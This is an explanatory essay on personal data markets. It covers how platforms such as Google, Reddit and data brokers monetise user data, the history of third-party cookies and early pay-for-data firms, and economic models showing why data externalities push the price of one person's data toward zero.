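# Personal data markets: why no one bargains for users, and what follows for prices and regulation

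## What users sell, and to whom, when they use an online service

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as what they search for, where their phone has been, and what they buy, write and photograph. Companies collect it from people who use online services and make money from it, mostly by selling targeted advertising and to a smaller extent by selling or licensing the data itself. These dealings make up the market for personal data, in which the people the data comes from rarely see a price. A *platform* is a company that runs an online service and collects data from the people who use it. A *data seller* is a person whose activity or content produces data that a company acquires, whether or not money changes hands. The term covers nearly everyone who goes online, including many who don't think of themselves as selling anything.

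### From a search to a sale

To explain to the public how it makes money, Google uses the example of someone who wants to learn the guitar and searches for "online guitar lessons". Most searches bring up no ads. This one brings up an ad for a guitar-lesson site, which pays Google only if the learner clicks on the ad. When the learner does, the site has an advertising service save a cookie, a small file that lets the service recognise the same browser later. Some days afterwards, the learner opens a photography blog and sees an ad for the same lessons. The guitar site pays for this ad too. If Google placed it, Google passes most of the money to the blog and keeps the rest.

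So money has gone from the guitar site to Google and the blog. The learner, whose search and visit made the targeting possible, has neither paid nor received any money.

Google's *How our business works* says that the company never sells personal information to anyone and that advertisers pay for an ad's placement or its results. *Data on Internet Platforms*, by the economists Basulto and Öry, distinguishes between direct and indirect sales of data. In a direct sale, the buyer receives the raw data. In an indirect sale, the company keeps the data and uses it on the buyer's behalf, for instance by selling ad space aimed at a certain group of people. Google's account describes an indirect sale. The difference matters a good deal for privacy, since the advertiser never sees the user's record in an indirect sale, but it matters much less for who gets paid.

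Social media companies work similarly. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to describe what they did with data. *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), the FTC staff's report, found that most of the revenue from these services came from advertising, and that every advertising service in the study let advertisers target chosen audiences. A few of the companies carried no advertising and relied on subscriptions and add-on features, but they earned far less.

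Platforms also buy data. Most of those with an advertising business paid for data sets on attributes such as household income, location and interests, which they used to sort people into audiences for advertisers. Some of the suppliers were data brokers, which work for themselves and are one kind of *data intermediary*, an organisation that stands between data sellers and data buyers.

The FTC's case against the data broker Mobilewalla shows most clearly where brokers get their data. The company collected nothing directly from consumers, according to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). It bought location data and phone numbers from other brokers and took more data from advertising auctions. Many websites and apps sell ad space in these auctions in the milliseconds before a page finishes loading. The exchange that runs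 the auction sends details about the user to possibly dozens of bidders, as FTC staff explain, although only the winner uses them to place an ad. The details Mobilewalla received included a device's advertising identifier, the time and, if the person had location sharing on, a precise position. The FTC alleged that the company kept these details even from auctions it lost, and so got the data without paying for the ad space. Between January 2018 and June 2020, by the FTC's count, it gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations. Mobilewalla settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from collecting data in these auctions for any purpose except taking part in them.

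AI developers are more recent customers. 404 Media's *Reddit* reports that Reddit, a network of discussion forums, said in a securities filing that it would keep selling users' content to companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Reddit still earns far less from these sales than from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $847 million from advertisers and $48 million in "other revenue", according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Other revenue includes premium subscriptions as well as data licensing, going by the description in PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with $585m revenue in Q3*, so licensing brought in at most about 5 percent of the total. The AI companies pay Reddit, which users have already given the right to sell their posts.

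### An exchange without a price

Reddit's users license their posts to the company by accepting its User Agreement. In the version in force since July 2026, which Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI* quotes, anyone who posts grants Reddit a "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable" licence to the content. Reddit may pass that licence on to others, and the agreement names AI training among the permitted uses. Nobody negotiates this clause, because it is part of a standard-form contract, which one party drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. Such contracts spread along with free, advertising-funded services. Google (2026) says its current US terms reflect how its business works, the laws that apply to it and its own long-held beliefs, but does not list users' wishes. Under its European terms, Google promises advance notice of a change that hurts users. A user whom the change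 leaves more than slightly worse off may end the contract and take their content along, but has no right to propose a different clause.

Users have some choice short of leaving a service. Google lets them turn off personalised ads, delete their stored activity and use many of its products without signing in. But Google decides which controls to offer, and none of them lets users set a price for their data.

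Whether users are trading their data for online services is disputed. Google says advertising pays for services that everyone then gets free of charge, which would make them a gift. FTC staff took the opposite view, that people pay for these services with their data. The economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, likewise describe exclusive rights to users' data as part of what people pay for Gmail. The case for calling it an exchange is that each side gives the other something it wants, and that the platform would offer less if it got no data in return. In Cong and Mayer's (2023) model of competing platforms, in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, companies at first set low prices to attract users and collect their data, so users are compensated through a discount.

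A price of zero is the difference between two unstated prices, one for the service and one for the user's data. A user may exchange data worth $5, or data worth $50, for a service worth $5 a month, and the price shown is zero in both cases.

The idea of an exchange fails, though, for people who never signed up, because they get no service and have accepted no terms. FTC staff found that the companies also held data on these non-users, some of it from advertisers and other outside parties.

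### What sort of good personal data is

Most personal data is a by-product. The learner searched to find guitar lessons, and the search left a record. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas call this "exhaust data" in *Markets for data*. Low pay does little by itself to reduce the supply, because people keep searching even if they earn nothing from the data, whereas a farmer who earned nothing from milk would eventually sell the cows.

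Data is also *nonrival*, meaning that many parties can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that any number of firms could work with the same location history or medical record at the same time. They conclude that society may gain when data circulates widely, and that giving consumers property rights could bring the economy close to the best outcome. *Is data nonrivalrous?*, a commentary from the US research centre CGO, objects that these conclusions depend on how the two economists define data and rivalry. Koutroumpis and his co-authors make the more modest claim, which is harder to dispute, that wide circulation may lower a data set's strategic value to its holder but does not stop anyone from using it.

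A data seller can sell a location history to one company and still sell it to another. But the seller cannot take it back, and a company that is refused may find the same record elsewhere, as Mobilewalla did when it bought from other brokers. Leaked data is difficult to trace because the recipient can reorder the numbers or include them in a statistical analysis until nobody can tell where they came from.

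One person's data is also informative about other people. A shop can upload its customer list to a social network, which matches the names to accounts and then shows the shop's ads to a "lookalike audience" of similar users, who may never have dealt with the shop. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a deal an *externality*, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. A *data externality* is the effect one person's data has on similar people by helping to predict what they will do or want. If thousands of new parents let an app record what they buy, a shop can guess what the next new parent will need, and perhaps charge more for it.

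Because of this overlap between people's data, a dataset can have a high *total value*, which is what the whole dataset is worth, but a low *marginal value*, which is what one more person's data adds. A navigation app that tracks the speed of a million cars can spot a traffic jam just as well without data from one more car. Basulto and Öry conclude that a platform with millions of observations needs to pay a new user only for what that user's data adds, which may be close to nothing even if the whole dataset is worth billions. Formal models of data externalities show that the price can fall even below the cost to the person of sharing the data.

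### Who makes the data

Platforms can reasonably object to being described only as buyers of data that users produce, since they help produce it. Without a search engine, the learner's wish to play the guitar would have left no record, and somebody had to build the engine, the servers that log its use and the software that turns logs into predictions. In Cong and Mayer's model, users' activity and platforms' spending on infrastructure jointly produce the data. Raw data is also rarely worth much on its own. Koutroumpis and his co-authors class it as an intermediate good, which someone must combine with other data and analyse before it is useful.

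Cong and Mayer extend the argument to a case in which users own their data and can sell it to every platform. Because data is nonrival, users would do so, and a platform that had paid to collect the data would lose exclusive control of it. The platform would then invest less, so less data would be produced and services would improve more slowly. Anyone who thinks users should receive all the revenue from their data has to address this loss of investment, and cannot do so by claiming that platforms contribute nothing.

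Joint production does not, however, settle how the parties should divide the proceeds. A restaurant needs a kitchen as well as cooks, but the cost of the kitchen doesn't mean the cooks should work for free meals. Nor does the model show that platforms collect the right amount of data. Each user in it is too small to take account of how their data affects other users, competition or the platforms' plans. Evenly matched platforms collect too little data, while a platform that is far better than its rival at processing data can collect too much and use the resulting lead to charge more.

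### Two sides of very different size

How the proceeds are divided depends on *bargaining power*, the share of the gains from a deal that a party can secure. That power depends on what each side would lose without a deal. When someone gives up a search engine, they lose the service, and the company loses one record among billions.

The number of buyers matters too. A *monopsony* is a market with one dominant buyer, or a few, able to hold down the price paid to sellers, as when a single dairy buys the milk of every farm in a valley. The word fits data imperfectly, since people use several platforms, but more platforms need not mean better terms. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) models a user who gives data to platforms in return for services, and a company that buys the data from the platforms. Its running example is the payment firm Mastercard, which sells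 information on cardholders' transactions. Each platform in the model adds random noise to the data before selling it, and chooses how much. If the buyer values the data highly, every platform enters the market and the user joins them all. A privacy-conscious user then has a net gain of zero, because the loss of privacy cancels out the benefit of the services. The buyer gains, since it pays each platform only the marginal value of its data. The model has only one stylised user, and users may do better in real markets, but the result is a reason to doubt that competition between platforms will get users better terms.

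Companies do negotiate over data. Koutroumpis and his co-authors write that brokers such as Acxiom, which trades in consumer data, buy and sell through contracts that the two parties negotiate. These licences can cover confidentiality, commercial use and even the right to audit the other party. FTC staff found, however, that platforms often relied on template language when they shared data with outside companies. Even so, a company that dislikes the template has lawyers who can ask for changes and data scientists who can estimate what the data is worth.

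Billions of people use these services, and each deals with the companies alone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported 3 billion users in 2023. In a Pew Research Center survey that the FTC staff cite, 67 percent of American adults said they did not understand what companies were doing with their data, and 73 percent believed they had little or no control over it. Users would be unlikely to find out by asking, since not one of the nine companies gave the FTC a full list of the outside parties with which it shared personal information, even though the FTC had the legal power to demand answers.

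These billions of people have no *representative*, meaning a person or body with authority to negotiate, refuse or sue on behalf of many data sellers. Workers facing a few large employers formed unions, and farmers facing a few large buyers formed cooperatives. Users of online services outnumber both groups and supply something companies want. Why does no one bargain for them, and how much would they gain if someone did?

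## How platforms came to collect data without paying for it

Companies traded in personal records long before social media existed. According to Laudon's *Markets and Privacy* (1993), the three largest American credit agencies held 400 million records, and the 200 largest information resellers held 600 million. Customers could pay to learn a stranger's bank balance, rental history or recent phone calls. The people in these records had almost no part in the trade and received nothing from it.

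The companies that built the web in the 1990s adopted an existing practice of collecting personal data without paying for it, along with the legal rule behind it. They then found cheaper ways to record much more.

### Who owns a fact about a person

In most countries nobody owns facts about a person, so whoever records them may use them within the limits of privacy law. Samuelson (2000), in *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, describes the traditional American view that no one can own information as such. A patient whose doctor passes her medical history to an employer may be able to sue under contract or privacy law, but she has no property right in the history. When Samuelson wrote, someone who filled in a product warranty card had no legal right to stop the manufacturer from selling the details to other firms.

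There are good reasons for the rule that people don't own the facts about themselves. Without it, a journalist would need a senator's permission to report how the senator voted. But companies have tended to apply the rule only until they collect the data. *The Two-Tiered Ethics of Electronic Data Processing* (Byrne, 1996) describes the data industry as holding that data belong to no one before they are collected and are property afterwards, so that only someone who takes them from the collector is stealing. *Rule by Data* (Pistor, 2020) likens this to the old rule on wild animals, which belong to nobody until somebody catches them.

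Legislators gave data collectors some support. Pistor points to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which treats hacking into a database much like theft, and to a 1996 European directive that protects databases if compiling them took a substantial investment. Both laws protect the company that holds the data but give no share in it to the people the data describes.

Privacy law limits what a collector may do, more tightly in Europe than in the United States. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a person's consent or some other legal ground. Pistor observes that most people click "agree" without hesitating. American law relies more on notice, so a site posts its terms, which few people read, and treats anyone who keeps using it as having accepted them.

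### The cookie, and a default that browser makers refused

Early web servers could not tell whether two page requests came from the same visitor. This made it hard to run an online shop, because the server could not connect a customer's basket with their payment. Netscape solved the problem in September 1994, at the request of a business customer, by building cookies into the first public version of its browser, though few users knew the cookies were there.

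A web page can also include an image, such as an advertisement, from another company's server, and that server can set its own cookie, called a *third-party cookie*. An advertising network that supplies images to a thousand sites can recognise the same browser on all of them and build a list of what its user reads and buys.

In December 1995, a small group within the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that agrees on the internet's technical standards, began work on cookies. By February 1996 it had identified third-party cookies as a considerable threat to privacy. The group reasoned that a person who visits a newspaper's site can expect the newspaper to set a cookie, but has no reason to suspect that an advertising network is setting one too. In its standard, published in February 1997, the group told browser makers to reject third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them.

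By then the advertising networks had a business to defend. DoubleClick, which became one of the best known, had incorporated in January 1996, a month after the engineers started. The networks had not known about the engineers' discussions, which were open to anyone, and they protested that the new default would ruin them. The engineers replied that networks could still deliver advertisements without third-party cookies and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking people across websites.

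The engineers kept their default, but it made little difference because Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies switched on. Both companies gave browsers away and sold server software to businesses, so they had more to lose by annoying websites and advertisers than by annoying users. A revised standard, published in October 2000 with much the same privacy provisions, also had little effect.

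Netscape added a setting that let users refuse third-party cookies, but few people seem to have refused cookies of any kind. In a 2001 count covering more than a billion page views, users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies. Many people had never heard of cookies, and those who turned them off found that shopping sites stopped working, so the low rate is weak evidence that people did not mind. The advertising networks insisted that their profiles were anonymous. In January 2000, news broke that DoubleClick, which was merging with the database marketer Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 users without their knowledge and planned to sell them. A federal investigation followed.

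Accepting third-party cookies by default was the step towards free data collection that was most plainly a choice, because two companies decided not to adopt a workable alternative that had already been written down. Safari and Firefox now block these cookies by default, but according to TinyFish's *The Cookie That Couldn't Be Killed*, Google's Chrome still accepted them by default in 2026.

### From search logs to phones

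All search engines keep logs, at least to find faults and improve their results, but Google also used its logs to make money. In October 2000 it launched AdWords, its system for selling advertisements beside search results. In 2002 it began to charge by the click and to rank advertisements partly by how often people had clicked on them. Each click then helped Google decide which advertisement would earn the most from the next person who typed the same words. In 2008 Google bought DoubleClick, which gave it data on what people did on other companies' sites.

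Facebook's experience suggests that people objected most when they could see the collection happening. In November 2007 it introduced Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Users protested, some sued, and Facebook closed the programme in 2009. In 2010 it offered websites a "Like" button, which let Facebook record a logged-in user's visit to a page even if the user never pressed the button. Facebook did not show these visits to users' friends, and the button spread across the web.

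Cookies work poorly in phone apps, so Apple gave each iPhone an advertising identifier in 2012, and Google soon did the same for Android. The broker Mobilewalla later matched these identifiers with people's locations. Sensors in phones and other devices further weakened consent. People can at least click a button on a website, but Pistor notes that when sensors collect the data, companies often need only give notice, and the law then infers consent. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites.

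### What the brokers had gathered by 2014

The resellers that Laudon described in 1993 grew along with the web. In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine data brokers, including Acxiom, to explain where their data came from and what they did with it. The FTC (2014) reported that the nine held billions of pieces of data covering nearly every American consumer. One had information on 1.4 billion transactions and 700 billion data elements. Another added more than 3 billion data points to its database every month.

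Much of the brokers' data came from offline sources, including warranty registrations, magazine subscriptions, purchase histories and records of religious and political affiliation. The brokers collected it largely without people's knowledge and combined it with data from online sources. Seven of the nine brokers in the study had shared information with another of the nine, so a consumer who wanted to correct a mistake might have to trace it through several companies they had never dealt with.

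The brokers also sold conclusions they had drawn about people, sorting them into groups such as "Rural Everlasting", for single people over 66 with little education and low net worth. A motorcycle dealer could use a list of "Biker Enthusiasts" to offer discounts, but an insurer could treat the same list as a sign of risky behaviour, and the people on it would not know how it had been used.

The FTC saw benefits in data brokers' trade, which helps companies prevent fraud and consumers find products they like. It asked Congress to give people the right to see their data and suppress its use, to make retailers tell customers when they passed data on, and to require a central website where brokers would identify themselves. These measures all concern what people can know or refuse, and the FTC did not propose that brokers pay anyone.

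### A market in which people would have been paid

A plan to pay people for their data has existed since the start of the web. Laudon, an information systems professor at New York University, proposed treating data as property more than two decades before economists proposed treating it as labour. He published the best-known version of his plan in 1996.

In the 1993 draft, a credit card company could keep using a customer's payment history to approve her next purchase, since it had gathered the history for that purpose. To sell the history, it would have to use a National Information Market, where companies would buy records in baskets covering perhaps 1,000 people each. Part of the price would go into an account in each person's name. People could set their own price above a fixed minimum or block sales, and a tax on each transfer would pay for the market's upkeep. Laudon expected few people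 to do their own trading. Agents with legal duties to their clients would accept deposits of information, as banks accept money, and look for the best return for a fee. In the 1996 version, as Samuelson describes it, local banks would be the agents, and using personal information without permission would be a crime.

Laudon mainly wanted to reduce the use of personal data, and he based his argument on externalities. A company that buys a mailing list does not pay for the time that thousands of people then spend on unwanted letters and calls, so it buys more lists than it would if it had to pay for that time. A higher price would make it more selective. Laudon did not promise anyone an income, and when critics feared that the poor would sell their privacy, he replied that the offers would probably be too low to tempt many sellers. That may be reassuring about privacy, but it is a large concession,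 because his scheme was also supposed to compensate people fairly.

No government set up such a market. It would have needed a new property right, a national exchange and a federal commission to oversee it, and the companies that would have had to pay for all this already got the data for free. American officials leaned towards a much lighter approach. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, had given qualified support to letting companies write their own privacy codes. Important details of the market were also missing. *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1997) still listed how to price a person's information and how to track its uses over a year as research questions.

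Samuelson doubted that property law was the right tool for personal data. It generally lets buyers resell what they own to anyone, as with a car. But a person might be happy to sell their medical history to a company for research and not want that company to pass it to an insurer. They would also have no idea, at the first sale, what the resale was worth. Samuelson preferred licences with default legal terms that would stop a buyer from passing data on without fresh permission. Such terms would be hard to enforce because leaked data is difficult to trace.

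### The companies that tried it anyway

Others expected businesses to do what governments had not. Noam (1996), in *The Revolution in Access Control*, accepted that electronic communication threatened privacy in the short term, but thought technology would eventually give individuals more bargaining power. By the end of the 1990s, commentators were predicting *infomediaries*, companies that would negotiate with data buyers on behalf of individuals.

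AllAdvantage, founded in February 1999, was the most prominent company to try paying users. Its members installed the Viewbar, a strip at the bottom of the browser that displayed advertisements and let the company record which sites they visited. Members earned 50 cents an hour, up to $20 a month (Cox, 1999, *Ad-backed 'Get Paid To Surf the Web' Service Launched*). AllAdvantage promised not to sell information that identified them.

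Members earned most of their money by recruiting other members. The Seattle Times' *Pay-To-Surf Pyramid Schemes Abound* (1999) reported that AllAdvantage by then paid for at most 25 hours a month, yet the average cheque was for $30 and the top member had received more than $4,000. At the original rate, a member would have earned $12.50 for 25 hours, so more than half of the average cheque must have come from referrals.

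Investors were covering the difference between what AllAdvantage paid its members and what advertisers paid the company. According to *AllAdvantage*, a business school case study (Hellmann, Mariani and Spenner, 2001), the banks preparing to take the company public pushed it towards a plan that would burn $600 million and take three years to reach a profit. Technology shares began to collapse in the spring of 2000, and advertising rates fell with them. In its farewell message, quoted in Internet News' *All Over at AllAdvantage* (2001), the company blamed changes in the advertising and capital markets.

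That explanation is only partly convincing, because a successor called Agloco started a few years later, when online advertising had recovered, and it also failed. Techdirt's *New AllAdvantage Meets Same Fate As Old AllAdvantage* (2007) reports that its revenue did not cover its operating costs. Both companies also had a problem that a better market would not have fixed. They paid users for what advertising networks and search engines were getting free from the same people, and they could not stop those competitors from doing so.

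AllAdvantage paid people by the hour regardless of how much their data would sell for, so its failure does not prove that personal data is worthless. It also did not bargain with any platform on its members' behalf. Supermarkets were already running a simpler scheme that survived. Laudon noted in 1997 that their discount cards paid shoppers for a record of their purchases by taking money off the bill. The shop needed no separate payment system, and shoppers had to come back to get the discount.

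### Control without ownership

Pistor argues that even if nobody owns personal data, platforms can make so much money from it because they control who can get at it. A platform keeps its database behind technical barriers and sells only the use of its predictions. Others are in principle free to record the same facts, but hardly any of them can do so for a billion people.

Pistor contrasts control over data with patents or shares, which would be worth nothing if courts did not enforce them. Control over data depends less on rights granted by a state, though it is supported by laws against hacking, trade secret protection and the contracts that users accept. Uncertainty about who owned the data also helped the platforms, because they could collect it and leave the question open. Pistor compares the process to the enclosure of common land in early modern Europe, where the law tended to confirm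 control that people had already established.

In Pistor's view, consent to take-it-or-leave-it terms does little to check this power. We would not accept such consent if a government agency demanded it as a condition of receiving a public service. Each user may still gain by handing over data to use a platform, even though all users would do better if they set the terms together.

In 1997, Laudon responded to the argument that companies create the data's value by compiling it. A thief who repairs and repaints a stolen car, Laudon argued, does not become its owner. The comparison assumes that the data belonged to the person, which the law denies. Pistor's argument does not need that assumption, because it concerns who has power over whom. Pistor is less persuasive in claiming that prediction lets sellers manipulate customers so well that real markets disappear. Pistor provides little measurement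 of the predictions' accuracy, and people ignore most of the advertisements they see.

### The case for free collection

This arrangement has considerable advantages. People try free services because they don't need a bank card or have to decide whether the service is worth the money. Facebook reached a billion monthly users in October 2012, six years after it opened to the general public. Many of them would not have joined if it had charged, and most people value the services they use for free at well above zero.

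Processing payments for single records would also have been too expensive. Laudon expected computers to handle each transaction for pennies, but each record is itself worth only pennies. If a list of 1,000 names sells for $50, each name brings in 5 cents. If a payment costs 3 cents to process, the person gets 2 cents, before the cost of checking identities or settling disputes. Pistor, who wants users to share in the profits, agrees that they would earn a pittance by selling their own raw data.

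Many users seem to have preferred free access. Samuelson cites survey evidence that most Americans would let businesses use their data in return for a clear benefit, such as a discount. This is decent evidence that people accept the exchange with supermarket cards, and perhaps with search engines. It is much weaker evidence about the brokers that the FTC studied, because people didn't know about that exchange and so could hardly have preferred it.

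The cost of small payments is a reason not to send a million people 2 cents each, but companies could still pay one larger sum to an organisation that represents them, or let them refuse. No such organisation existed in the 1990s, and the companies that wrote the terms had no reason to create one. When AI developers later sought text and images to train their models, platforms such as Reddit extended the same terms to them and licensed what users had written for one another.

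## Why one person's data sells for less than it costs that person

The cost of handling tiny payments explains why no company sends each user 2 cents, but not why a buyer would offer so little or why someone who cares about privacy would accept. A common explanation is that people care less about privacy than they claim. They say in surveys that it matters to them, then give up their data for a small reward, an inconsistency economists call the *privacy paradox*.

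In the model in *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), people accept little for their data because others like them have sold theirs, which already lets the buyer guess much of what it wants to know. This explains the low price without assuming that anyone is careless or insincere.

### How the model sets a price

The model has one platform and any number of users. Each user has a *type*, a number the platform wants to know, such as how far the person's holiday spending will be above or below average this year. Similar people have correlated types. If two sisters like the same sort of trip, a platform that knows what one will spend can make a good guess about the other. With a correlation of 0, knowing one sister's type doesn't help the platform guess the other's, and with a correlation of 1, it lets the platform work out the other's exactly.

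Each user has data to sell, equal to their type plus random noise. For example, last year's bookings are a useful but imperfect guide to this year's spending, since one of the trips might have been a present for a friend.

The platform combines all the data it buys to guess the type of every user, including users who sold it nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the error in these guesses as the average squared gap between the guess and the truth. *Leaked information* about a user is how much the platform's data, from that user and from others, reduces this error. If the error is 1 before the platform buys anything and 0.4 afterwards, the leaked information is 0.6.

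Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform, which can use it to aim advertisements or to charge people closer to the most they would pay. The user loses *v*, the value that user puts on privacy. If *v* is 0.5, a sale leaves the two better off in total because the user loses half of what the platform gains, but a user with a *v* of 2 would lose twice what the platform gains and should keep their data. The loss may come from higher prices or simply from a dislike of being known, and both count the same way in the model.

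The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer of money or a free service, and the users decide at the same time whether to accept. The platform knows how much each user values privacy, so it offers just enough to make selling no worse than refusing.

That can be very little, because refusing doesn't bring the leaked information down to zero. The platform can still guess from what other people have sold. All a user can prevent by refusing is the extra leakage that their own data would cause, and this is all the platform has to pay for. Let L be what other people's data already leaks about a user. If the user's type and the noise in the data each have a variance of 1, the price is

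price = v × (1 − L)² / (2 − L)

Here 1 − L is the error that remains after the platform has used everyone else's data. One more noisy record removes a fraction (1 − L)/(2 − L) of it. Both numbers shrink as L rises, so the price drops quickly. For a user with a v of 1.5, the formula gives these results:

| Leaked by other people's data (L) | Price at which the user sells | Privacy the user has then lost |
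|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.00015 | 1.49 |

When nobody else's data is informative, the price covers the whole loss. The user has the same v in every row but sells for almost nothing in the bottom row. An economist who looked only at that price would wrongly conclude that this person hardly cared about privacy.

### Two sisters who would both rather not sell

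Acemoglu and colleagues work through a case with two users, whose types each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). If only one of them sells, the platform gets leaked information of 1/2 about her and ρ²/2 about the other. If both sell, each gets

v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

Suppose the two sisters have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a v of 1.5. Both value their privacy more than the platform values the information, so neither should sell. The following figures are calculated from the paper's formula. Each sister sells her data for about 0.33 and loses privacy worth about 0.94. After paying them both, the platform gains about 0.59. The sisters together lose about 1.22 net of those payments, so society loses about 0.63.

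Each sister accepts because she has nothing to gain by refusing. If the other sells, the platform learns enough that she loses about 0.61 in privacy, whatever she does herself. Selling her own data adds 0.33 to that loss, and the platform pays her 0.33 for it. Nobody pays for the harm her sale does to her sister.

If the sisters' tastes were unrelated (ρ = 0), neither would sell, because each would want 0.75 for information worth only 0.5 to the platform.

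The sisters' similarity also makes two records cheaper than one. The platform would have to pay 0.75 to buy from one sister alone, but only about 0.67 in total to buy from both. Buying both is cheaper whenever the correlation is above about 0.85. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform can profitably buy from both sisters until v reaches about 2.8, when each values her privacy at nearly three times what the information is worth to the platform.

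The result depends on how the sisters respond to each other. At a price of 0.33, it would also be stable for both to refuse, and they would be better off. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users settle on whichever stable outcome is best for the platform, which leaves open whether users could refuse together.

### Who gets hurt when there are many users

With more than two users, the price each can get never rises when more of the others sell, and it usually falls, because a record adds less value to a larger collection. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their main results don't depend on the bell-shaped distributions they start with. The results also hold, with some adjustment, if the platform doesn't know how much each user values privacy, or if nobody knows exactly how closely users resemble one another.

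The market can be efficient even when the price of data is low. Users with a v of 1 or less always sell in this model, which is efficient because the platform gains at least as much as they lose. If all users have a v in that range, the externality moves money from them to the platform without making society poorer. The market is also efficient if the data of people who value privacy highly is uncorrelated with everyone else's.

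The damage comes when people who value privacy highly resemble people who don't. Suppose the sisters' correlation is still 0.9, but one has a v of 0.5 and the other a v of 3. By the paper's formulas, the first sister sells for 0.25, which exactly covers her loss. The second would want about 0.67, more than her data is worth to the platform, so she keeps it. She still loses about 1.2 because her sister's data reveals so much about her, and she is paid nothing. The platform gains about 0.66, much less than she loses.

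In a case like this, closing the market would leave society better off. Acemoglu and colleagues give a larger example with two communities of ten people. Everyone in the first has a v of 0.9, so they all sell. Everyone in the second values privacy more highly. The correlation between any two people in the same community is 0.05. If v is 5 in the second community, the paper's condition implies that a correlation of 0.08 between members of different communities is enough to make the market worse than no market. At that level, one person's type accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in another's, but the platform can combine data from all ten sellers.

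Closing the market looks attractive in the example partly because the first community has so little to gain from trade. With a v of 0.9, each unit of leaked information about its members adds only 0.1 to the combined payoff of the community and the platform. If v were 0.2, a ban would waste much more. A ban also stops sales that hurt nobody, so the paper also considers taxes on data and a trusted mediator who would remove what each record reveals about other people.

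### Why a second platform is not a cure

Sellers who get a poor price from one buyer usually hope another will offer more. Acemoglu and colleagues test whether this would help users by adding a rival platform to their model. Both platforms announce their prices, and each user joins one and decides whether to sell their data. Users also benefit more from a platform when more people are on it, as with a social network.

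Competition between platforms can raise the price of a person's data. If similar people split between platforms, each platform has less data for guessing about any one of them, so L falls and each person's own data is worth more. But a social network is less useful when half of one's friends are on another, so the total benefit to users and platforms can be lower than with a single platform. This can happen even where a monopoly would have been efficient, because a rival can attract users who want less known about them, although the information helps the platform more than it harms them.

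Competition between platforms can lead to the best outcome when people care a great deal about being on the same platform, because they may all leave together. Even then, worse outcomes remain possible. Overall, competition does not reliably correct the price of data, and it can make matters worse.

Users in this model join only one platform, though most people use several. The three-layer model by Fallah, Jordan and colleagues lets users join every platform, and a privacy-conscious user can still end up with no net gain.

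### What happens when the collector resells the data

The platform in this model uses the data itself. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) adds a producer who sells a product to the same consumers. An intermediary buys their data and resells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices.

The data can hurt consumers by showing the producer that they would pay more, which lets it raise its price. But consumers also learn about their own tastes from other people's data, as they do from ratings and recommendations. In the model they start out unsure how much they will like the product, so what they learn can be worth a lot. Someone who refuses to sell their data still gets this help, much as a person can use a search engine without logging in.

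As in the first model, the intermediary pays each consumer only for the harm that their own data adds. Bergemann and colleagues measure what the producer knows as the share of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the data explains. The consumer gets 3/8 of the increase in that share from their own record. Suppose everyone's data together explains 60 percent of the variation, and everyone else's explains 59 percent. The consumer then gets 3/8 of 0.01, or 0.00375. The producer pays the intermediary 40 times as much, a quarter of 0.60, or 0.15, for what it learns about that same consumer.

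The gap widens as the market grows. If the intermediary removes names before passing the data on, each consumer's payment approaches zero as the number of consumers grows, and the total paid stays below a fixed limit. Suppose half of the variation in what people would pay is common to everyone and half is personal, and each record contains an independent error with a variance of one half. Then the total paid to consumers never exceeds about 1.1 of the model's units of money, however many consumers there are. With a billion consumers, the producer would pay the intermediary about 125 million units. With enough consumers, the intermediary's profit per person is almost what it would be if it got the data free.

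This result does not depend on consumers settling for the intermediary's preferred outcome. To be sure of getting everyone's data, the intermediary could approach consumers one at a time, paying the first for their full loss and each later one for less. The total payment would grow without limit as the number of consumers rose, but so slowly that a billion consumers in the same example would share at most about 16 units.

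This depends on removing the names, however. If the intermediary passes on records that identify people, each consumer's payment stays above a fixed minimum however large the market gets. Other people's data can reveal only what a group has in common, so a buyer who wants to know what is peculiar to one person must still pay for it. The externality therefore explains well why nobody pays drivers for helping to measure traffic. It explains less fully why nobody pays for a location history tied to one phone, like those Mobilewalla gathered, because there it matters more that companies could collect the data without making an offer at all.

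The intermediary in this model has its own reasons to remove names, since consumers want more compensation if the producer will set a separate price for each of them. If consumers are similar, the intermediary earns more from anonymous data whenever anonymity benefits society as a whole. Bergemann and colleagues think this may help explain why the market research company Nielsen sells local totals rather than individual households' records.

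### When too little data changes hands

One person's data can also help others. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients trying a new therapy while a health shock affects them all. Each patient's experience reflects both how well the therapy suits them and the effect of the shock, and one patient alone can't separate the two. With data from many patients, each can compare their own experience with the average to remove the effect of the shock and see what the therapy did for them.

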